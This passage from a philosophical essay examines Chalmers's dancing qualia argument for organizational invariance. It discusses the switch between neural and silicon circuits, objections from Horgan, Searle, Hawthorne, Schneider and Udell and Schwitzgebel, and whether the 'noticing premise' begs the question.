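The trouble with a large circuit is that it may not leave the same person in place. If the switch exchanged half of the brain, an opponent could reasonably say that each flip creates a new person, and there is nothing odd about a new person who fails to notice a change from someone else's experience. Chalmers thinks that one might go as high as 20 or 25 percent without this problem. (Whether a smaller switch really leaves one subject and not two is in dispute, and van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima, in *Let’s Dance!*, accuse Chalmers of an equivocation that bears on it.)

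The calculation guarantees a smaller change than the one in the story about the apple. A stretch of 3 steps takes a red to a slightly different red, not to blue. Chalmers says that we may as well suppose the change is from red to blue, since it makes no difference to the argument. The logic is the same either way, but the last premise is a judgment about how hard something is to believe, and it is much easier to believe that someone misses a small shift in hue than a red apple turning blue.

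Chalmers gets a larger change by choosing carefully which circuit to switch. Colour experience is very unlikely to depend equally on every part of the brain. If it depends largely on a small area of the visual cortex, switching that area alone could change the person's experience from red to blue in one step. The circuit would then be small enough to avoid doubts about personal identity, and because one switch would cover the whole change, the argument would work against any inversion large enough to notice.

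This helps a lot if it is available, but I don't think the existence of a colour area shows that it is. An area can be crucial to colour vision because of what it does, while the opponent's claim is about what the brain is made of. The opponent could hold that the look of red depends on the material of the whole brain, as in Mogensen's neural holism. Replacing the colour area might then barely change the experience, and we would be back to the ten stretches.

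A holist could even try to resist the third premise by extending Mogensen's appeal to vagueness to inverted qualia. Suppose that brain activity produces red and silicon activity produces blue, and that the minimum share of neurons needed for red is again vague, between 30 and 70 percent. Red then shifts to blue somewhere in the series, but no stretch within that range definitely contains the shift. A switch that definitely turned red into blue would have to exchange more than 40 percent of the brain, well above the share that Chalmers considers safe.

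One could answer by installing ten switches, one for each tenth of the brain, and flipping them a second apart. The person would then go from clearly seeing red to clearly seeing blue in about ten seconds, while looking at the apple. If people survive the flip of one tenth, they presumably survive ten flips. But by the end none of the original neurons is in use, so anyone who doubts that a person could survive losing half a brain at once may start to have the same doubt around the fifth flip.

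### The circuit, the switch and the part left dangling

In the simplest version of the case, the two systems are an ordinary person and Bill, whose brain has silicon chips in place of neurons in one small region. (The noticeable change in experience could also occur between, say, 40 and 50 percent replacement, in which case the person's brain is already partly silicon.) Surgeons build a copy of Bill's silicon circuit and install it in the person's head as a backup. Like the chips in the fading argument, the copy has transducers to convert incoming signals and effectors to convert outgoing ones.

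At first the backup silicon circuit's effectors are not attached, so nothing it computes reaches the rest of the brain. The switch works at the points where the two circuits would affect other regions. Flipping it moves the neural circuit's outgoing connections aside and attaches the silicon circuit's effectors. The neural circuit then no longer affects the rest of the brain, and flipping the switch again reverses the exchange.

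Chalmers suggests leaving the transducers of both circuits attached the whole time, so that the backup receives every signal the neural circuit receives and is in the corresponding state when it takes over. He also allows a version in which the unused circuit has no inputs either, which he says would change a few details. Presumably one of them is that someone would have to copy the active circuit's current state into the unused one just before each flip. Otherwise the rest of the brain would suddenly receive signals that had nothing to do with the apple.

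After the flip, the person is more or less the same system as Bill, who sees blue, so the person now sees blue too. If someone flips the switch back and forth, the person's experience of the apple changes from red to blue and back. The person still behaves as before and can't form a new judgment, because their organization hasn't changed.

This description assumes that the disconnected circuit doesn't affect experience. Chalmers says that before the flip, the backup is so irrelevant to the person's processing that the person might as well have eaten it. He is right about processing, but the opponent believes that experience depends on something other than functional organization, so it isn't obvious that a circuit with no function in the person's brain has no effect on the person's experience.

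With both sets of transducers attached, the disconnected circuit goes on processing signals from the apple. If local activity in the visual cortex is enough for visual experience, as Lamme thinks, the disconnected neurons might go on producing an experience of red after the flip, and the silicon might have been producing one of blue before it. Both experiences might then be in the person's head all along, and the flip would change neither.

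Chalmers's variants deal with this particular worry. If the switch destroys the neural circuit, as he suggests it might, no neurons are left to produce red, but the person can't be switched back. Cutting off the unused circuit's inputs as well as its outputs allows repeated switching, but this answers the worry only if the circuit then becomes inactive.

In any case, the argument can do without the assumption. Consider the whole operation from the original person to Bill:

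| Stage | Active circuit | Disconnected circuit | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the operation | Neurons | None | Red |
| Backup installed | Neurons | Silicon | ? |
| Switch flipped | Silicon | Neurons | ? |
| Neurons removed | Silicon | None | Blue |

The opponent has already accepted the entries for the first and last stages. In principle, surgeons could make all three moves between them while the person looks at the apple, without altering any signal that reaches the rest of the brain. However the opponent fills in the question marks, the experience has to get from red to blue in three moves. If red and blue are 30 steps apart, at least one move must cover at least 10 of them. An opponent who thinks that disconnected circuits affect experience can therefore say that the colour changes when a surgeon adds or removes such a circuit rather than when the switch flips, but the person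 would not notice that change either.

### Crossing the wires twice

Terence Horgan suggested to Chalmers a different switch that seems to make dancing qualia quite ordinary. It rewires the connections from the eyes so that blue inputs affect the central areas of the brain as red inputs used to, and it rewires everything downstream to keep the person's behaviour the same. Flipping it would almost certainly change the person's experience, yet they would behave as if nothing had happened.

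Chalmers replies that the downstream rewiring would be a vast task, involving much more than crossing wires. The central areas send out retrieved memories, motor instructions and much else, so there is no single "red output" to exchange for a "blue output". Finding the right signals would probably require simulating what the central areas would have done without the rewiring. The simulation, rather than the central areas, would then be controlling the person.

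Even if the rewiring were feasible, it would preserve behaviour but not functional organization. The central areas would be in a different state after the flip, so the person could notice the change. Chalmers imagines that it would feel as if a puppeteer were interfering with one's actions. This reply is good because the backup circuit was supposed to produce someone who doesn't notice at all, whereas Horgan's switch produces someone who notices but can't show it.

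### Speed, history, small shifts and the corner of the eye

Chalmers admits that the argument has four gaps, and argues that none of them leads to a position worth holding.

A backup circuit has to run at the same speed as the rest of the brain, so surgeons can't expect to swap parts successfully between the original and a much faster or slower isomorph. Such a system can still be an isomorph because functional organization, as Chalmers defines it, doesn't include durations (the bell counter is the same device whether someone knocks every second or every year). In the 1995 paper, Chalmers points out that the experiment can use a version of the isomorph that runs at the right speed. The only remaining possibility is that changing the speed alters experience even though changing the material doesn't, which he finds arbitrary.

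This is a satisfactory answer to someone who distrusts silicon, because silicon running at the speed of neurons doesn't differ from them in speed. It is less satisfactory for Block's nation with radios. By Chalmers's rough figure, the population would have to run about a million times faster to resemble a brain. At its actual speed, a glance that takes a third of a second would last nearly four days. No population could serve as anyone's backup circuit, so the switch argument doesn't apply to it directly. It would be odd if slowing a system down changed its experience of red to blue, but it is less odd to suppose that experience requires processes of a certain speed, and calling this requirement arbitrary doesn't refute it.

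A switch also can't vary history, since the person has the same past before and after the flip. The argument therefore doesn't rule out the hypothesis that someone born in the Southern Hemisphere sees green where a physical twin born in the North sees red. (The fading argument can vary history, because it compares separate systems.) Chalmers finds it reasonable that the past affects experience by affecting the brain, but on this hypothesis, events long ago and far away would affect present experience without having left any trace in or near the brain.

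The gap also matters for the main case. Because Bill sees blue, Chalmers infers that the person also sees blue after the flip, but Bill has been using his chips for longer. If the past could affect experience directly, the person might go on seeing red.

Some philosophers tie experience to a system's past in a more plausible way than by birthplace. Chalmers mentions Bogen (1981) and Lycan (1987), who suggest that qualia require teleology, which means roughly that the system's parts must be there for a purpose. On this view, a nation or a pail of water that came to be organized like a brain by accident would have no qualia. Chalmers objects that this makes the presence of experience depend on history, but people who hold the view probably accept that already. Still, the view is little help to someone who denies experience to Robot in particular, because engineers put its chips there for a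 purpose.

The argument may not rule out very mild inversions. If the experiences of two isomorphs differ as dark red differs from a slightly darker red, there may be no noticeable difference across any of the ten stretches, and a subject who notices nothing when the switch flips is not making a mistake. Chalmers replies that one would expect either all kinds of inversion to be possible or none, and that a world which allowed only small inversions would be arbitrary.

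I find this the weakest of Chalmers's four replies. It is plausible for an inversion in the strict sense, in which colours trade places. But the gap in the argument leaves room for slight shifts, and one quantity often depends only slightly on another. If material had a weak influence on experience and organization had a strong one, we should expect small shifts without large ones. Chalmers adds that one could also accept such differences as too slight to be interesting. They may be, but organizational invariance requires isomorphs to have *exactly* the same kind of experience. Even a switch for a small colour area, which would rule out every noticeable inversion, is not evidence against a difference too small to notice.

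The remaining gap concerns experiences outside attention. While a person attends to an apple, colours at the edge of the visual field might change without the person noticing. People do miss changes in the world in this way. Simons and Rensink (2005), in *Change blindness*, describe a striking failure to see large changes that people would normally notice easily. Frankish (2025), in *Consciousness is not what it seems*, gives the example of a street scene on a screen in which a car changes colour during a flicker. Viewers will probably miss the change. Chalmers cites early experiments of this kind by Rensink, O'Regan and Clark (1995), and notes that they typically have a short interval between two images. His own scenario has no interval, and the person is attending to the apple.

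To use this gap, an opponent must say that material affects colours at the edge of the visual field, while organization alone fixes those at the centre of attention. Chalmers asks whether an inverted green at the edge would then flip back to red when the person attends to it. If it did, the person would fail to notice that change too, even as they began attending to the colour. A more cautious opponent could correctly say that the argument provides no evidence about unattended experience, but it is hard to see why anyone who accepted the argument for the apple would expect different laws at the edge of the visual field.

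### The same switch against absent qualia

The switch argument also applies when the system at the far end of the series has no experience. If experience fades along the series, there must be two systems that differ by only a tenth of the brain but noticeably in how vivid their experience is. If both are put into one head with a switch between them, Chalmers can object as before that each flip would change the uniforms at the basketball game from vivid to tepid or back without the person watching noticing.

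An opponent who accepts the case of Joe, the fan whose experience has half faded, now has to accept something stranger. Joe's experience is at least steady, and he may have had it for years, whereas the person with the switch fails to notice their own experience changing as it happens.

But this helps only against opponents who think that experience fades. If experience vanishes all at once at a critical neuron, flipping a switch for that neuron produces gaps in consciousness rather than changes within it. Nobody would notice the gaps. In the dancing case, as Mogensen points out, the subject is conscious throughout. The switch also doesn't work against his own answer to the fading argument, because on his view no flip could give the person a duller experience that they fail to notice.

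### Which argument is stronger

In both the paper and the book, Chalmers considers the dancing argument stronger than the fading argument, even as a case against absent qualia. Someone might reluctantly accept fading qualia, he writes, but dancing qualia are "an order of magnitude more difficult to accept", because the change is immediate and it is strange for a subject to miss something so striking and dynamic.

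Mogensen reports that Chalmers later reversed this ranking and now considers the fading argument stronger, citing a note in *The Character of Consciousness* (2010). Mogensen doesn't give Chalmers's reason, but there are grounds for the later ranking in the 1996 book, where Chalmers already says that the dancing argument leaves open a few more loopholes. Joe's mistake in the fading argument is also simpler, because he is wrong about an experience he is having now. It doesn't matter whether he can compare it with an earlier one, or whether he is the same person who had the earlier one. However, the fading argument has no force against inverted qualia, so the claim that a silicon isomorph would see the same red depends on the switch.

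## Why the subject would notice nothing

When Chalmers writes that the person with the switch notices nothing, "noticing" could mean saying that the experience has changed, being disposed to say so, judging that it has changed, or being aware of the change without making any judgment. Flipping the switch leaves the person's functional organization as it would otherwise have been, which rules out some of these kinds of noticing more directly than others.

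| What "noticing" means | Does the same organization rule it out? | Further assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting the change | Yes | None, if the person's surroundings are also the same |
| Being disposed to report it | Yes | None |
| Judging that it happened | Not on its own | Organization, or at least present physical state, fixes such judgments |
| Being aware of it without judging | Not on its own | Awareness of a change is a kind of cognitive processing |

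The meaning of "notice" matters because the argument relies on two claims: that the subject notices nothing, and that a rational, attentive subject could hardly fail to notice. If noticing means reporting, the subject certainly doesn't notice, but this need not be absurd, since people can be aware of things they can't report. If it means being aware, failing to notice would be very strange, but it isn't obvious that the subject fails to. Judging is the best candidate for a meaning that makes both claims true, so the argument depends heavily on what determines a person's judgments.

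### The comparison with an unflipped switch

Chalmers compares two courses of events that start at the same moment, one in which someone flips the switch and one in which nobody does. Comparing the person before and after the flip would prove little, because a person's thoughts change from one second to the next anyway.

Let $s_t$ stand for the states of all the person's components at time $t$, and $i_t$ for the inputs at that time. The functional organization includes a rule $F$ that gives the next states:

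$$s_{t+1} = F(s_t, i_t).$$

At the moment of the flip, the silicon circuit is in the state that corresponds to the neural circuit's state, so $s_t$ is the same whether or not the switch is flipped. The silicon circuit also follows the same rule, so $F$ is the same. With the same apple in front of the person, the next state is therefore the same. The person then moves and speaks in the same way, so the later inputs and states also match.

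Suppose the device that rings a bell at every fourth knock has received two knocks, so A is in state 0 and B is in state 1. Someone then replaces the circuit that serves as A with a man whose hand is lowered. At the third knock he raises his hand, and at the fourth the bell rings, exactly as it would have with the old circuit. The device's table has no row for A being replaced by a man. To ring when someone replaced A, the device would need an extra component to detect the replacement, which would change its organization.

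In the same way, Chalmers argues, the person's organization rules out a start of surprise, a remark or even a brief lapse of attention. The person's dispositions also stay the same, because a functional organization includes what a system would do with other inputs. Someone who saw the apple turn blue and kept quiet would still report the change if asked, but the person with the switch would not. If a friend asked about the colour half a second after the flip, the person would give the same answer as if nobody had touched the switch.

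The switch can't click or tingle, because either would give the person an input they would not otherwise have had. Brains are also noisy, so the rule $F$ may give only probabilities. The person might happen to jump in surprise just after the flip, but the flip doesn't make this more likely.

### What the subject judges

If judgment is functional, the rest of the argument follows, because a flip that leaves the organization as it would have been adds no judgment. But many of Chalmers's opponents deny that organization determines experience, and they could also deny that it determines judgment.

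Even without the functional account, Chalmers finds it extremely implausible that replacing a neural circuit with a silicon one that has the same organization could add a judgment as significant as "My qualia just flipped". He thinks such a judgment could only occur in a disembodied mind of the kind Descartes believed in.

He says little more to support this, but his set-up provides an argument. After the flip, the person is physically just like Bill, apart from the disconnected neural circuit. Bill has seen blue all along, so presumably he doesn't judge that his experience has changed. If the person with the switch does judge that the apple has just turned blue, something must explain why the two differ. The disconnected circuit can't easily explain it, since it no longer affects the rest of the brain. Their pasts also differ, but have left the same traces in the parts of their brains that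 are in use.

The same reasoning applies when someone flips the switch back. The person is then just like someone who has used the neural circuit throughout and has seen only red.

The argument assumes only that two people in the same physical state, apart from an idle circuit, will make the same judgment about whether their own experience has just changed. It doesn't need the further assumption that organization determines judgment, so a physicalist who thinks that beliefs depend on biochemistry can accept it. Someone who rejects the assumption would have to hold that the past can affect present beliefs without leaving a trace, or that beliefs can vary independently of the brain.

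### Searle's trapped subject

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), which Chalmers quotes, Searle imagines a subject who does know what is happening. Doctors gradually replace a patient's brain with silicon, and the patient finds that his conscious experience is shrinking while his outward behaviour stays the same. When the doctors hold up a red object and ask what he sees, he wants to cry out that he is going blind. Instead he hears his voice, which he can't control, say that he sees a red object. His experience eventually shrinks to nothing, but his behaviour continues.

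If this could happen, neither of Chalmers's scenarios would involve a mistaken subject. A person with the switch would see the apple turn blue, be horrified, and hear their own voice go on calmly describing a red apple. This would be an awful situation, but it would not be a case of someone being wrong about their own experience. (Searle also considers a patient whom the silicon gradually paralyses, but that patient is no longer an isomorph.)

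Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient could support the new beliefs. A belief need not affect behaviour, but unless one is a very strong kind of dualist, it must be reflected in some process. Searle's patient has acquired the belief that he can't see, the desire to cry out, and a feeling of amazement. His remaining neurons can't support these new states, because they are doing exactly what they did when they supported his ordinary thoughts about what was in front of him. Searle surely doesn't mean that the silicon supports them either. The only other possibility is some magical interaction between neurons and silicon that never affects the processing.

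Chalmers grants that it might just seem plausible for a change of material to turn a few experiences from red to blue. He finds it much less plausible that such a change could turn the thought "Nice basketball game" into "I seem to be stuck in a bad horror movie!" A law with that result would be arbitrary, since the same organization would produce contentment in neurons and despair in silicon.

Searle could reply that beliefs depend on the right kind of material rather than on organization, since he already holds this view of thought and understanding. But this would at most explain how the patient might *lose* beliefs as the silicon spreads. In the story he gains beliefs, which happen to be true and to fit his situation exactly. It is hard to see where they come from if the neurons are doing nothing new and the silicon is the wrong material to produce beliefs.

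Horgan's switch did not have this problem, because it left the brain's central areas in a different state, which could support the thought that something was wrong. Searle's patient has no such difference in the brain, so Chalmers's reply seems right about the story as Searle tells it. But the reply doesn't yet address the possibility that an experience brings awareness or belief with it without any neuron doing anything new.

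### Awareness that comes with the experience

Some philosophers hold that nobody can have an experience without being aware of it. In *Having Experience and Knowing Experience*, Shabasson (2024) treats awareness of an experience and knowledge of what it is like as part of phenomenal consciousness. Someone who sees a ripe strawberry has a reddish experience, is aware of having it, and knows that it is reddish and not greenish. Shabasson quotes Joseph Levine's remark that qualia "are such as to necessitate awareness of them" and a similar statement by Philip Goff about pain.

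If this is right, the person with the switch is aware of red before the flip and of blue after it. Their organization can't prevent this, because on the opponent's view it doesn't prevent the blue experience either. But someone can be aware of one colour and then of another without being aware that the colour has changed.

An opponent who insists that the person is also aware of the change has to reject an assumption that Mogensen spells out, which is that noticing requires a kind of cognitive processing that depends on the brain's fine-grained functional organization. Without that assumption, the person might be aware of the flip in a way that never affects their attention, memory, judgment or speech. This may be coherent, but it doesn't help the opponent much, because the person would be fully aware that the apple had turned blue while sincerely judging that it had stayed red. That is hardly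 less strange than missing the change.

A belief that changes along with the experience would help more, and Chalmers has a theory on which such beliefs exist. *The Content and Epistemology of Phenomenal Belief* (Chalmers 2003) starts from Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has only ever seen black and white. When Mary first sees a tomato, she learns that tomatoes cause experiences of a certain quality, and she forms a concept of that quality, R. Chalmers then adds Inverted Mary, a physical and functional twin whose experiences of red and green are swapped. She learns that tomatoes cause experiences of a different quality, and she forms a different concept, G. The two women therefore have different beliefs, although their brains and surroundings are physically identical.

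Chalmers explains this with what he calls direct phenomenal concepts. Someone forms one by attending to a quality of their experience and making that quality part of a concept. He compares the concept to a slot and the quality to what fills it. Mary's slot contains red, so her concept is about red, and Inverted Mary's contains green. If an experience changes very quickly, the content of the slot changes with it, so the concept changes at the same time.

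On Chalmers's account, one kind of belief about one's own experience can't be false. If Mary attends to her experience and thinks "this is R", where "this" and "R" come from the same act of attention, the experience she is thinking about also determines what she is thinking. But Chalmers points out that few beliefs about experience are of this kind. When people think "I'm in pain" or "this looks red", they usually apply a concept they already had, and they can be wrong. Someone who expects to be burned may briefly take a cold sensation for a hot one. People can also be wrong when they compare two experiences, even if they have a direct phenomenal concept of each.

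Inverted Mary is incompatible with the functional account of judgment, since she is Mary's functional twin but has a different belief. Chalmers's views are still consistent, because he needs Inverted Mary, like a zombie, only to be conceivable. If organizational invariance is true, functional twins in fact share their beliefs. But the dancing qualia argument starts from the assumption that organizational invariance is false. Under that assumption, his later theory implies that the person with the switch gets a new belief. They can truly think "this is R" before the flip and "this is B" after it, where B is the corresponding concept of blue.

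### Fred and Twin Fred

Hawthorne's *Direct Reference and Dancing Qualia* uses a thought experiment to show what a subject with such beliefs would get right and wrong. Fred and Twin Fred are physical duplicates. Someone tells each of them that the right side of his visual experience will suddenly change three or four times in the next five minutes without his knowing it. This is a lie in Fred's case, and he sees a uniform red throughout, but it is true for Twin Fred, whose experience on the right side switches between red and blue.

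Each man attends to his experience at certain moments, forms direct phenomenal concepts of its qualities, and says "Thus is thus". At two minutes, both uses of "thus" express a single concept that he formed from the left side. At three and four minutes, he forms one concept from the left side and another from the right, and judges that they pick out the same quality.

| Time | What each man compares | Twin Fred's right side | Fred's judgment | Twin Fred's judgment |
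|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | Left with itself | Irrelevant | True | True |
| 3 minutes | Left with right | Red | True | True |
| 4 minutes | Left with right | Blue | True | False |

Since the men are physical duplicates, they make the same sounds with the same slight hesitation at three and four minutes. But on Chalmers's theory, only Twin Fred's beliefs change. At three minutes he judges that red is red. At four minutes the slot for the right side contains blue, so he judges that red is blue, a false belief of the form R = B in Chalmers's notation. He can also correctly think "this is R" about the left side and "this is B" about the right.

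So Twin Fred is right about each half of what he sees and wrong only about whether the halves match. His experience determines which colours his judgment is about, but not whether he judges them to be the same or different. That seems to depend on his brain, which does what Fred's does. Direct phenomenal concepts don't help Searle's patient for the same reason. They can give a subject new beliefs about the colour in front of them, but not the belief that the colour has changed.

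One could still object that judging two things to be different may itself be a kind of experience, which a change of material could bring about. Chalmers leaves open whether the cognitive side of these concepts consists in functioning, the experience of thinking, or both. But Bill has the same silicon circuit as the person with the switch, so any feeling of "that's different" it produced in that person it would presumably also produce in Bill, even though his colours have never changed.

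Twin Fred's mistake at four minutes doesn't depend on memory, since both colours are in front of him at once. Chalmers's switch would produce a similar case if it were connected only to the circuits for the right half of the visual field. A person looking straight at an apple would then see one half as red and the other as blue, while judging that it was red all over.

Hawthorne himself wants to show that one can't comfortably combine the conceivability of Twin Fred with the view that the content of a direct phenomenal concept is simply the quality it refers to. On that view, Twin Fred makes the same judgement at two minutes and at three, namely that red is red. But at two minutes he can be certain of it by reasoning alone, whereas at three minutes he has good reason to hesitate. The same problem arises with "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus", two names for Venus. It is trivial that Hesperus is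 Hesperus, but astronomers had to discover that Hesperus is Phosphorus. Hawthorne concludes only that anyone who finds Twin Fred conceivable can't claim to know with a priori certainty whether two of their colour experiences match.

Chalmers has replied that an ideal thinker could still justify Twin Fred's judgment at three minutes by reasoning alone. He compares it to arithmetic. If someone arranged Fred's mind so that he sometimes thought that 5 + 7 = 12 and sometimes that 5 + 7 = 14, and couldn't tell the difference, perhaps neither thought would be justified, but the correct one could still in principle be justified a priori. On this account, Twin Fred's hesitation only reflects highly unusual cognitive functioning.

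This may save the theory of concepts, but it fits awkwardly with the dancing qualia argument. Twin Fred's brain works the same way as Fred's, so his functioning can be unusual only in how his beliefs relate to his experience. In the 1995 paper, by contrast, Chalmers says that Joe's cognitive mechanisms work as well as anyone's *because* Joe is a functional isomorph. Mogensen reports Block's objection that this standard of health begs the question. Chalmers could answer that he finds it incredible that a subject with a normal brain would have such abnormal beliefs, but he can't also use the normal brain as proof that nothing has gone wrong with the subject's thinking.

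### What a real trial would show

Chalmers considers trying the experiment on himself. The practical difficulties would be immense, but surgeons could in principle install the circuit, and he could tell the world what happened. He sees no point in it, because we already know the result. He would report a constant shade of red and would become even more convinced that organization determines qualia. He admits this would not be proof, but thinks the evidence "will be hard to seriously dispute".

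It is actually easy to dispute, and the reason is the comparison between flipping and not flipping. Let $C$ be the hypothesis that the experience changed, $\bar C$ the hypothesis that it didn't, and $N$ the report that nothing changed. By Bayes' theorem,

$$\frac{P(C \mid N)}{P(\bar C \mid N)} = \frac{P(N \mid C)}{P(N \mid \bar C)} \times \frac{P(C)}{P(\bar C)}.$$

If the silicon circuit is an isomorph of the neural one, the subject's report is equally likely whether or not the switch changes their experience, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Someone who thought before the trial that there was a 20 percent chance of a change should still think so afterwards. Adding a control group wouldn't help, because subjects with a dummy switch would give the same reports as subjects with a real one.

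The prediction that Chalmers would become more convinced is probably correct, but it has the same weakness. If his experience turned blue, he would become convinced in the same way, and he would be wrong. He could perhaps answer that a subject whose experience stays red has better evidence than one whose experience changes, since on his theory people are directly acquainted with their experiences. Hawthorne points out that Twin Fred is wildly irrational on this view of evidence, because his beliefs don't fit his experiences, and finds that implausible. Even if Chalmers is right about evidence, the subject with the better evidence can't use it to show anyone else that they have it.

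Someone who already believes that a rational subject would notice any significant change doesn't need the trial either, because they can conclude from the argument about organization that the experience will stay the same. The trial could still test the engineering, since if the subject said that the apple had turned blue, the surgeons would know that their circuit did not do everything the neurons did.

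### Schneider's chip test

In *Artificial You* (2019), Susan Schneider proposed the Chip Test, which uses reports of this kind to find out whether silicon can support consciousness. She worries that people may one day be able to replace their brains with silicon for durability or speed, and that if silicon can't support consciousness, this would be a kind of suicide that their friends and family might never detect. *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness* (Udell and Schwitzgebel, 2020) describes and criticizes the test.

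In the test, doctors temporarily suppress the activity of a small part of the subject's brain and have a chip take over its function. The subject then introspects. If some part of the subject's experience has gone missing, the subject says so and the doctors stop. Otherwise they go on to the next part. If they replace the whole brain and the subject never detects a loss, Schneider concludes that these chips support consciousness. A failed test proves less, because the cause might be bad engineering. Only a long record of failures would be evidence that silicon itself is the problem.

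Schneider doesn't trust what a person with a completely silicon brain would say about their own consciousness, but she does trust a subject who has had only one part replaced. She thinks consciousness depends on many parts working together and that replacing one small part won't end it all at once. The chips must therefore be smaller than any brain region that a theory of consciousness treats as crucial.

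Udell and Schwitzgebel object that the people who need this test have no reason to believe its result. Anyone who is confident that the final silicon brain would be conscious doesn't need a test. Someone who doubts it must think that a silicon brain can produce sincere-sounding reports of consciousness without being conscious. But the subject near the end of the procedure is almost the same as the subject at the end, so the doubter should distrust both. The doubter should wonder whether the late subjects' introspection is accurate or, if introspection is accurate by definition, whether they are introspecting at all. Replacing the brain slowly doesn't remove this doubt, since it is sometimes easier to fall into an error gradually than all at once.

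They illustrate this with a deliberately simple model of the brain. Suppose an introspection module detects what a person is experiencing by querying other regions, and region B normally hosts the experience of thirst. Doctors replace region B with a chip that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. When the module queries region B, it gets the same answer the neurons would have given, so the person concludes "Yes, I'm still feeling thirsty," whether or not the chip supports any feeling of thirst. If the doctors replace the introspection module itself, the person may no longer be introspecting at all, at least if introspection has to be conscious.

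Schneider's test has the same problem as Chalmers's trial, except that a report of "no change" isn't guaranteed, because Schneider thinks that silicon chips will never be exact isomorphs of neurons at the smallest scale. A subject might really notice something, but only because the chip sent a different signal to the rest of the brain, not simply because it was made of silicon. The test is therefore sensitive to differences in function. It could be useful for checking whether a replacement brain has the right organization at some intermediate scale, and Udell and Schwitzgebel recommend it for this more modest purpose. But someone who worries about the material itself has no reason to expect that a loss of consciousness would come with a different signal.

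In *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*, Schwitzgebel (2024) asks why people who doubt what Robot says about its experience should trust the intermediate hybrids. This objection is less damaging to Chalmers than to Schneider, because Chalmers does not rely on the hybrids' reports. He knows before the first operation what they will say, and he argues from how badly mistaken some of them would be. He also gives a reason for treating Joe differently from Robot. If Robot has no experience, there is in a sense "nobody in there to be wrong", whereas Joe falls under Chalmers's generalization about rational conscious beings. The doubter can still ask why that generalization should hold for a being whose brain is half silicon, when everyone we have learned it from has a brain made of neurons.

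## Must a significant change in experience be noticeable?

An opponent of organizational invariance can accept that the person with the switch notices nothing, and maintain that the apple still turns from red to blue in the person's experience. To rule this out, Chalmers needs a general claim about conscious beings, called the noticing premise. He writes that when someone's experiences change significantly and the person is rational and paying attention, "one should be able to notice the change".

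Chalmers explains that two experiences differ "significantly" if one person who had both would notice the difference. Taken literally, this makes the premise true by definition and useless. An opponent could answer that the person with the switch has both experiences and can't tell them apart, so in this case red and blue don't differ significantly. The premise therefore needs an independent measure of difference, and ordinary vision is the obvious choice. Red and blue are far apart by this measure because people can easily tell when a red light turns blue. The premise then becomes the substantive claim that anyone whose experience changes by that much could notice, however the change came about.

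The other conditions exclude cases that Chalmers accepts can happen. People may miss changes at the edge of the visual field because they aren't attending to them, and someone who is delirious may be wrong about almost anything. In discussing Joe, the fan with half-faded experience, Chalmers also requires that the subject have the concepts needed to form judgments about experience, so a newborn baby is not a counterexample.

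The premise also requires only that the subject *can* notice the change. An attentive person might miss a change because they are working out what to say next, but they could look out for it if you warned them that the colour might change. A warning doesn't help the person with the switch. Their functional organization includes how they respond to warnings, so they will watch the apple as hard as they can and still report a steady red.

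Chalmers offers all this as an empirical hypothesis. He grants that unnoticed dancing qualia may be logically possible, though "only just", and compares them to the possibility that the world came into existence five minutes ago. He mentions that some philosophers might go further and say that qualia are by definition things whose differences subjects can notice, but he calls this view controversial and doesn't rely on it. As Mogensen emphasizes, Chalmers treats people's access to their own experience as a regularity known from observation.

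### How close the premise is to the conclusion

Take one rational and attentive subject. Let $S$ mean that their experience changes significantly, $N$ that they can notice the change, and $F$ that the change comes with a difference in functional organization, compared with what would have happened otherwise. Then

$$S \rightarrow N, \qquad N \rightarrow F, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \neg F \rightarrow \neg S.$$

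According to the noticing premise, a subject can notice any significant change in the experience they are attending to. Someone who can notice a change is disposed to judge, and usually to say, something they otherwise would not. So if noticing is a matter of judgment, and judgments depend on functional organization, a noticeable change in experience requires a change in function. Together, these claims imply that the experience a subject is attending to cannot change significantly while function stays the same.

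This claim is already organizational invariance for large changes within one attentive person. The series of brains and the switch extend it to two separate systems. That extension takes some work, but anyone who rejects organizational invariance will see that the two steps together imply it, and will reject the first step.

Does the argument beg the question, then? The premises of a valid argument always contain its conclusion in some sense, so that can't be the complaint. The complaint has to be that nobody has a reason to accept the premise unless they already accept the conclusion. Chalmers does have a reason to offer, since people notice large changes in their experience all the time. But in all the familiar cases, function changes too. When a light turns from red to blue, the eye sends different signals and the brain goes into a different state. The observations therefore fit two generalizations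 equally well:

- A rational, attentive subject can notice any significant change in their experience.
- A rational, attentive subject can notice any significant change in their experience that makes a functional difference.

One principle says that an attentive subject would notice any significant change in experience. A weaker principle says this only of changes accompanied by a change in functioning. They disagree about the switch in the dancing qualia case, which is supposed to change the subject's experience without changing how the subject functions. Reporting such a change would itself be a difference in functioning, so nobody could have reported an exception to the first principle that the second allows. The absence of such reports therefore doesn't favour either principle.

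Chalmers could reply that the first generalization is simpler, and that one shouldn't add an exception to a good rule just to save a theory. This would be a strong reply if the exception had no other motivation, but there is a reason for it that doesn't depend on any view about silicon. Brains notice things by responding to signals, so it would be surprising if a brain could notice something that made no difference to any signal.

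The premise can be shown to be close to the conclusion in another way. Suppose the switch can be built as described. If isomorphs differ in experience in the way the opponent supposes, flipping the switch produces an unnoticed change. Conversely, if flipping it produces an unnoticed change, then the person with the switch flipped and the same person with it left alone would be isomorphs with different experiences. Each hypothesis implies the other, so they must be equally probable. Chalmers's argument can therefore lower someone's confidence in inverted isomorphs only if they find the case of one changing subject easier to judge than the case of two separate subjects.

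Many people probably find it easier to accept organizational invariance than to accept that a significant change in experience could go unnoticed, and some of Chalmers's opponents seem committed to the premise that it couldn't. The traditional argument for inverted qualia starts with someone who wakes up and *notices* that the sky looks red. When Searle imagined a patient whose experience is shrinking, he described the patient as aware of the change but unable to say so, rather than as mistaken. The dancing qualia argument shows people who hold this premise that two of their beliefs conflict, and it doesn't beg the question against them. But it doesn't force someone to give up any belief if they never expected introspection to detect a change that has no effect on the brain's signals.

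### The stranger behind the door

Psychologists have found that people miss surprisingly large changes in a scene. If attentive people often miss significant changes in their experience, the premise that such changes must be noticeable is much less plausible. Whether the experiments weaken the premise depends on whether the viewers' experience changed or only the scene did, and on where their attention was.

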